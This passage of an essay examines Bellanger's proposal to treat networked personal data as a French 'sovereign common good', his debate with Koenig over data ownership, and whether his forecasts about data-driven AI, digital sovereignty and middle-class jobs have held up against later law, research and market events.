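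The sums would be small. Koenig mentioned 10 to 15 cents as the value of a piece of data, but replied that a grain of wheat is also worth almost nothing, yet a tonne has a price. He also said that personal data would be worth €1,000 billion in Europe by 2020, which is about €2,000 for every inhabitant of the EU. Facebook's total revenue per European user in 2018 was about $37. In its study, the Conseil d'État valued one person's data at cents, perhaps rising to a few euros, and expected companies to keep offering standard contracts that exchange a service for data. The Fondation Digital New Deal, borrowing Bellanger's word "réseau", explained in a report that one person's data are worth little because data gain most of their value when someone links them to other people's.

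Europeans have since seen a version of Koenig's price for privacy. In November 2023 Meta began charging EU users from €9.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram without advertising. Meta wrote the contract and set the price, which it cut by 40% a year later under pressure from regulators. The European Commission fined Meta in 2025 for making users choose between paying and accepting tracking. The subscription gave people a way to keep their data, but little of the bargaining power that Koenig expected from a market.

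Koenig's answer to the address book problem was that software contracts could divide rights so finely that everyone in a group photograph could choose whether to be recognisable and perhaps earn something from it. Bellanger replied with the example of a party where many guests talk to a voice assistant and their phones connect to one another. Every guest would have to consent to each use, or computers would sign contracts that the guests knew nothing about. Resale makes this worse, because if each buyer resells to three others, five rounds of resale bring in 363 more companies.

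Koenig's software might one day handle the photograph, which shows who has a claim, but it could not handle the supermarket study, because the shopper who pays more isn't in it and has no contract to sign. Koenig never answered that example. He did say that his location data revealed nothing about other people, but two phones that spend every night at the same address reveal a good deal about each other's owners. He also didn't answer Julien Aubert, a deputy in the audience, who imagined a lorry driver selling data that later helped to train an AI to replace lorry drivers. Drivers who had refused to sell their data would also lose their jobs.

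Koenig made the stronger argument about the power of the state. If a government needs data for a public health database, he said, it should have to expropriate the data, which limits what it can take and lets people appeal. He feared that treating data as a common good would let the state control everything without such limits. Bellanger relied on his right to vote, as he later did with Longuet, but a vote is little help to someone whose data the majority is happy to use. He also suggested that free-software communities could act as a check.

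Koenig was less fair to the Conseil d'État. He said it had rejected ownership to protect people from themselves and to spare the police and tax authorities trouble. But its study had argued that the law could make some rights impossible to sell, and that the authorities would still be able to keep most police and tax files if people owned their data. The Conseil was more worried that ownership would turn basic limits on what companies may do with data, which apply even when a person consents, into restrictions on property, making them harder to defend in court.

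By the end of the debate, the two men's positions were closer than they sounded. Bellanger had pointed out that consent under the GDPR applies to a specific purpose, so a sale of data would really be a licence. When a member of the Conseil d'État asked what a seller would give up, Koenig said he had in mind something like copyright, on top of basic rights that nobody could sell. They still disagreed about whether individuals or the law should decide how companies use data.

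### From indivision to a sovereign common good

Bellanger's alternative was indivision, the arrangement under which French heirs jointly own a house until the estate is divided. He preferred it to a commons run on trust because the rules of indivision work even with crooks and people who refuse to cooperate. But those rules suit data badly. Any co-owner can normally demand a division or sell a share, and selling the whole generally requires unanimity. Bellanger says data cannot be divided, and 67 million people will not all agree to a sale. He would have to keep the idea of shared rights and write new rules for it.

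Bellanger also changed his label for networked data. In December 2014 he called them a "collective good". In the debate with Koenig he said they were neither a collective good nor a public one, because they belonged neither to the community nor to the state. In 2019 he told the Sénat that they were a "sovereign common good", and that creating it meant the "socialisation or nationalisation" of data. Nationalisation would make the state the owner, which he had ruled out a year earlier.

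Batho and Grandguillaume (2016), two deputies who had quoted his book in another amendment, tried to put a similar idea into law. *Amendement No CL125* proposed that linked data about several people should belong to nobody and be open to everyone's use. They modelled this on an article of the civil code that lawyers apply to things like air and the sea. Taken literally, the proposal would have opened the data to Google as well, so its effect would have depended on the detailed rules. Nobody moved the amendment in committee.

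Parliament instead followed the Conseil d'État, which had recommended "informational self-determination", a principle from German constitutional law. The government explained in a reply to the deputy Philippe Le Ray that the 2016 law for a Digital Republic gives everyone the right to decide and control how others use their personal data. Bellanger had already told the Assemblée nationale that this was a false power, comparing it to letting car buyers choose whether to have seat belts.

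The scheme he described to the senators would require companies to put French rules into operating systems, store data in France, and encrypt them under French protocols before sending them abroad. He had given the parliamentary commission the example of a museum, where anyone could see the number of visitors, fewer people could see visitor profiles, and only the justice ministry could learn names. In 2018 he added that companies would need permission from a data agency to unlock the profiles.

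Daniel Le Métayer, a member of the commission, objected that data do not fall neatly into three levels, because they identify people to varying degrees. A 2013 study of 1.5 million mobile phone users supports him, finding that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A company with access to detailed profiles might therefore work out who the visitors were without the ministry's key.

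### Who would decide

Bellanger wanted the CNIL to become the data agency. For a German company to do business in France, the French agency would need an agreement with its German counterpart. He did not say who would choose among competing uses, such as medical research and advertising, or how citizens could overrule the agency.

He was also vague about what an individual could refuse. When Longuet asked whether the common good would be compulsory, Bellanger talked about seat belts and vaccination, and said that in a democracy people may harm themselves but not others, which amounts to a yes. He had been blunter with Koenig, saying that individuals were in too weak a position to be left to choose whether to give their data. Yet he also told the Sénat that people would keep the right to withdraw, correct or erase their data. If data really are a ball of wool, withdrawing one person's data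 affects everyone else's, and he never explained which right would prevail.

France could not adopt the whole scheme alone. The GDPR forbids member states from restricting the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. Another EU regulation, which began to apply twelve days after Bellanger's hearing, bars governments from requiring companies to keep non-personal data in one country, except for reasons of public security. Bellanger mentioned Thierry Breton's idea of a "Schengen of data", but his starting point was storing data in France.

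Bellanger called consent under the GDPR a "parody" because people click without reading. The criticism is fair, but consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and regulators can rule it invalid, as the CNIL did when it fined Google in 2019. The law also covers predictions better than Bellanger acknowledged. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information must receive the same protection as sensitive data, so an insurer that used a shopper's receipts to predict cancer would probably have to follow the rules for health data. These rules protect the shopper when the insurer assesses her, but they give her no say in the study that made the assessment possible. *Vers une protection collective des données personnelles*, published in the Annales des Mines in 2022, proposed adding a collective dimension to the GDPR.

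The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people control over data without ownership. The user of a connected car or tractor can obtain the data it generates and pass them to an independent repairer, and the manufacturer needs a contract with the user to exploit non-personal data. This is close to Koenig's wish to let individuals decide. But the right does not allow users to send the data to the largest platforms, and Bellanger would approve of this limit on individual choice. Public bodies can also demand data from companies in emergencies.

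The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, is the closest thing to Bellanger's idea of data as a common good. Bourcier and de Filippi had also argued for a collective right over health data in *Vers un droit collectif sur les données de santé*. Most of the regulation's rules on research will apply from March 2029. National bodies will then issue permits to use health records without asking each patient, though patients will be able to opt out. Nobody may use the data to raise someone's insurance premium. The regulation settles who decides how medical records are used and what an individual can refuse, but it does not cover receipts that an insurer obtains from a supermarket.

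## How he applied the argument to artificial intelligence, and how it has held up

Bellanger wanted French control of data partly because he expected artificial intelligence to depend on data. In the 2018 debate published by Bellanger and Koenig, he said that AI feeds on data and would soon transform everyday life. He added that a Chinese and an American digital empire were forming, while Europe was a "buffet gratuit" (free buffet).

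In May 2019, Bellanger asked Longuet and the other senators to imagine a car race in which each engine's power is proportional to the size of its fuel tank. The tank stands for a company's data, which power its "learning machines". In a speech that November, "Trois empires et un garde-manger" ("Three empires and a larder"), he argued that without digital sovereignty, AI would be the most radical means of subjugating Europe. *Génération nu* (Bellanger, 2022) returned to the subject in the voice of a student who grew up online.

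He does not call AI a résogiciel in any of these statements. He comes closest in *Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?*, where linked operating systems form one overall intelligence, but that describes connected machines more than software that learns from examples. His argument still applies to AI, because a company collects data through its phones and search engine, trains better software on it, and so attracts more users, who supply more data.

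All four statements came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, most commercial AI recommended videos, targeted advertisements or recognised speech. Those tasks depend heavily on a company's own records of its users, so the fuel tank was a better image for AI in 2019 than it is for today's general-purpose models.

### Assisted intelligence

The "nu" in *Génération nu* is short for *numérique* (digital) and also means "naked". The student complains that whenever he wants a loan, a home or a job, machines search everything he has ever written and produce a score that nobody dares to challenge. European law has since made challenges easier. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, which brings it under the GDPR's limits on such decisions.

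Later in the essay, the student says he prefers to speak of "assisted intelligence", meaning software that strengthens its user's own reasoning. He expects that everyone will be able to create autonomous programs without effort, and that people will use these programs to feed false information to the companies that watch them. Bellanger also had more conventional benefits in mind, and told Koenig that France could considerably improve public health if it organised health data differently.

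The forecast about programming has held up well. People with no training now create working software by describing what they want, which is called vibe coding. A French technology podcast, *Le « Bluenami » va-t-il freiner l'intelligence artificielle ?* (2026), reported in November that a Frenchman had built a social network this way. The same episode covered Survival LLM, a free AI system that runs entirely on the user's computer. Survival LLM is close to what the student wants, because no company sees the questions.

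Most people instead use assistants that run on a company's servers. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. Until the order lapsed that September, those users could not permanently erase their conversations. The term "assisted intelligence" doesn't distinguish between software that its user controls and software that helps its user think but is controlled by someone else.

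### The money and the three currencies

In the November 2019 speech, Bellanger compared the €1.5 billion that France had promised for AI between 2018 and 2022 with the research budgets of the large technology companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $21.4 billion on research and development in 2018, or about €1.5 billion every 30 days.

The comparison is a little unfair to France, because Alphabet's figure covers everything from phones to driverless cars, while the French one leaves out private research. OpenAI is a better comparison. In July 2019, four months before the speech, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, less than France planned to spend. OpenAI concentrated on training a few very large models. France could have afforded to do the same at that point, but it divided its money among research institutes, doctoral students, a supercomputer and support for industry.

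Money has since become a much bigger obstacle. Alphabet's capital spending reached about $91 billion in 2025, much of it on servers and data centres. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, but a large part was to come from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Foreign owners would therefore control many of the new data centres.

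Bellanger proposed an economy with three currencies: security, data and money. He seems to mean that a project can lose money and still be worth paying for if it makes the country safer or brings data under its control. The United States has long bought technology for similar reasons. In 2013, the CIA signed a $600 million cloud contract with Amazon, which gave the agency a secure service and Amazon a customer whose trust impressed others.

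Bellanger's scheme provides no way to convert between the three currencies. If a French supplier charges €10 million more than an American one to store medical records, a ministry has to decide whether keeping them out of reach of American courts is worth that much. France faced this choice in 2019, when its new national platform for health data chose Microsoft as its host. The scheme would have made officials consider the security risk, but it offers no way to measure it, and a company with good political connections could claim that almost any subsidy serves national security.

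### Does the largest holder of data win?

The fuel-tank image implies that twice as much data makes an AI system twice as powerful. Researchers have measured something quite different. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the error the models made in predicting the next piece of text:

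error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and *A* and *B* are constants. Doubling the text reduces the last term by about 18%, and halving that term takes about twelve times as much text. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the results in 2024 and found that halving it takes closer to seven times as much. The formula does not mean that progress stops, because a small fall in error can greatly improve what a model can do. But each additional page of text reduces the error less than the one before, whereas Bellanger had told Koenig that an extra piece of data is worth more to whoever already has the most.

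The formula also shows why having plenty of data is not enough. The computing work needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a company that doubles both the amount of text and the size of the model needs about four times as much computing.

Computing power can also partly replace data. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford used only 200 million tokens, or word fragments, but set no limit on computing power. They trained on the same text repeatedly, used stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined several models. Their best method needed about a fifth as much text as their standard one to reach the same result. Leading companies train on trillions of tokens, far more than in this experiment, but the team projected that the saving would persist with more text.

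Companies can get more use out of their training text by having a model rewrite it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from ordinary web pages. With large amounts of data, though, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster. The Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar benefit for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Training once on ten rewritten versions of a text gave 28.9% correct answers on a factual quiz, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original. But rewriting cannot reveal new facts, such as what a particular shopper bought last week. Insurance, Bellanger's own example, depends on that kind of fact, so his claim is stronger there than for general models.

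The market has also developed differently from what he predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without first owning a search engine or a social network. Much of the text for OpenAI's early models came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Anthropic bought and scanned printed books, and also downloaded millions of pirated ones. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. *Génération nu* had declared that the barrier to entry was no longer capital but data, yet Anthropic used capital to overcome the data barrier.

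Moonshot didn't own a search engine or social network either, and it competes in China with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have far more users. Yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores in December that it was about three months behind the best closed models. Meta has more than three billion daily users, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory.

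Jean-Claude Seys, the president of the Institut Diderot, had anticipated part of this. In his preface to the debate in Bellanger and Koenig, he noted that many companies and administrations make poor use of the data they have. He still expected the few that could exploit their data, such as Google and Amazon, to concentrate power.

Google is the best evidence for Bellanger's argument, though mainly because of its access to users. It can put its Gemini models into Search, Gmail and Android without persuading anyone to install a new app. By July 2025 its AI-written search summaries reached two billion people a month. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base the next version of its AI models on Gemini, which gives Google a place on the iPhone as well.

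Google's search data still matter too. During the American antitrust case over search, an OpenAI executive testified that the company had asked Google in 2024 to let it use Google's search results in ChatGPT, and that Google had refused. OpenAI could train a leading model without Google's data, but it wanted the search results so that ChatGPT could answer questions about current events.

The refusal did not stop ChatGPT from competing with Google in its main business. According to OpenAI figures reported by *Le « Bluenami » va-t-il freiner l'intelligence artificielle ?*, searches in ChatGPT now amount to 20% of Google's volume. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, and people might never have made some of these searches on Google. Even so, a newcomer has built a very large search business against a rival with more than twenty years of search records.

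ChatGPT's success could still restart the process that Bellanger described. OpenAI trains on its users' conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for consumers in 2025. These conversations show where an assistant misunderstood people and how they corrected it, which web pages rarely do. A later entrant would lack these records, so they may help established companies stay in the market, even though access to data did not determine who could enter it.

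### If chips and cloud services matter more

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need a store of users' data, but they needed computing power and got much of it from the companies that Bellanger had warned about. Those established companies therefore profit even when a newcomer builds the better model. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic and rent it servers. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI.

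An article on Dominique Boullier's website, boullier.bzh, connects this dependence to a choice of method. It argues that companies in California and China try to improve AI by "brute force", with ever larger training sets, and that this requires the specialised processors that Nvidia sells at a high price. The article presents the Chinese company DeepSeek as a challenge to these companies' case for urgency. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and had never been money.

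Bellanger did consider hardware. The student in *Génération nu* begins his survey of France's position with processors, saying "La fonderie est le fondement" (the foundry is the foundation), and finds France out of the race for the most finely etched chips. A page later, Bellanger treats data as "the real treasure" without considering what happens if a country has plenty of data and no chips.

Chips also complicate his idea of a cyber-empire, which is supposed to control its own processors. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States has more power over this chain than anyone else, yet it could not quickly replace either company. ASML also gives Europe, which Bellanger saw as a larder for the empires, one of the scarcest parts of the chain.

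After this change, the résogiciel idea fits cloud companies better than chip makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine servers, networks and software, and store their customers' data in the same system. A bank that builds its services around one of them will find it expensive to leave, even if the cloud company never looks at the bank's records. Nvidia has great power over the supply of AI, but it does not stand between a bank and its customers, and calling it a résogiciel would broaden the term to mean any important technology company.

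The proposed remedy has held up less well, because making French data a sovereign common good would not give France processors or data centres, and French companies would still have to rent them. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, make a related criticism of the European Union. Journal du Net's *Souveraineté de l'IA* (2026) reported in September that they argue the EU treats cloud services and AI as separate markets, although sovereignty in AI is impossible without sovereignty in the cloud. They say Europe's AI strategy may be deepening the dependence on American technology it is meant to reduce.

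This dependence became easier to see in June 2026. According to Atlantico's *Néo-féodalisme planétaire* (2026), the American administration made Anthropic withdraw its most capable models after banning the company while secretly continuing to use its technology. FW.MEDIA's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* (2026) reported that the ban on the models, Mythos and Fable, immediately entered the European debate on digital sovereignty. The student in *Génération nu* had complained that France's main software was foreign and that its owner could revoke the licences at any moment without compensation. Anthropic was selling a Fable model to the public again by the end of the year.

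Open-weight models offer some protection against such decisions. A French company that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can run it on its own servers, and neither Moonshot nor a foreign government can switch off that copy. The company would give up about three months of progress, which matters little for most office work. It would still need foreign chips, and Moonshot could keep its next model closed. This dependence falls far short of subjugation, but it would become more serious if the best open models stopped keeping up with closed ones.

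### The middle classes

Bellanger forecast that the network would do to the middle classes what globalisation had done to the working classes. He based this on what he called the "complete automation" of work. When people cited the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which new industries replace old ones, he replied that the destruction could happen in one country and the creation in another. In *Génération nu*, a lecturer explains that the students of the 1960s competed with the people beside them, those of the 1990s with workers in Asia, and today's with machines.

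To support this, the essay cites the American National Bureau of Economic Research and attributes 50 to 70% of the changes in American wages since 1980 to a 15% fall in the pay of manual workers whose tasks machines took over. The figures match a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, but that study concerns routine work, including much clerical work, and the 15% was the fall in real earnings of men who had not finished high school. Bellanger presented automation as only now reaching office jobs, but the study included many office jobs that automation had affected decades earlier.

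Globalisation is a demanding standard for judging the forecast. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses were heavily concentrated in manufacturing areas, many of which had not recovered years later.

So far, the evidence on AI shows a narrower effect than the closure of a town's main factory. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some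 signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for such jobs. A larger loss might begin this way, since a profession that stops recruiting shrinks as its older members retire.

Announcements of job cuts are harder to interpret. *Le « Bluenami » va-t-il freiner l'intelligence artificielle ?* listed cuts or reorganisations at Microsoft, Canva, Amazon and the French branches of Meta and Google in the autumn of 2026. It left open how far AI was responsible, because companies were also saving money to invest in AI. Job cuts made to pay for data centres result from AI, but AI is not necessarily doing the work of the employees who lost their jobs.

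Jobs have also been lost in the United States, the country Bellanger expected to gain them when he described social networks in California and redundancies in Picardy. Some of the clearest losses in the payroll study were among young American software developers, whose employment had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.
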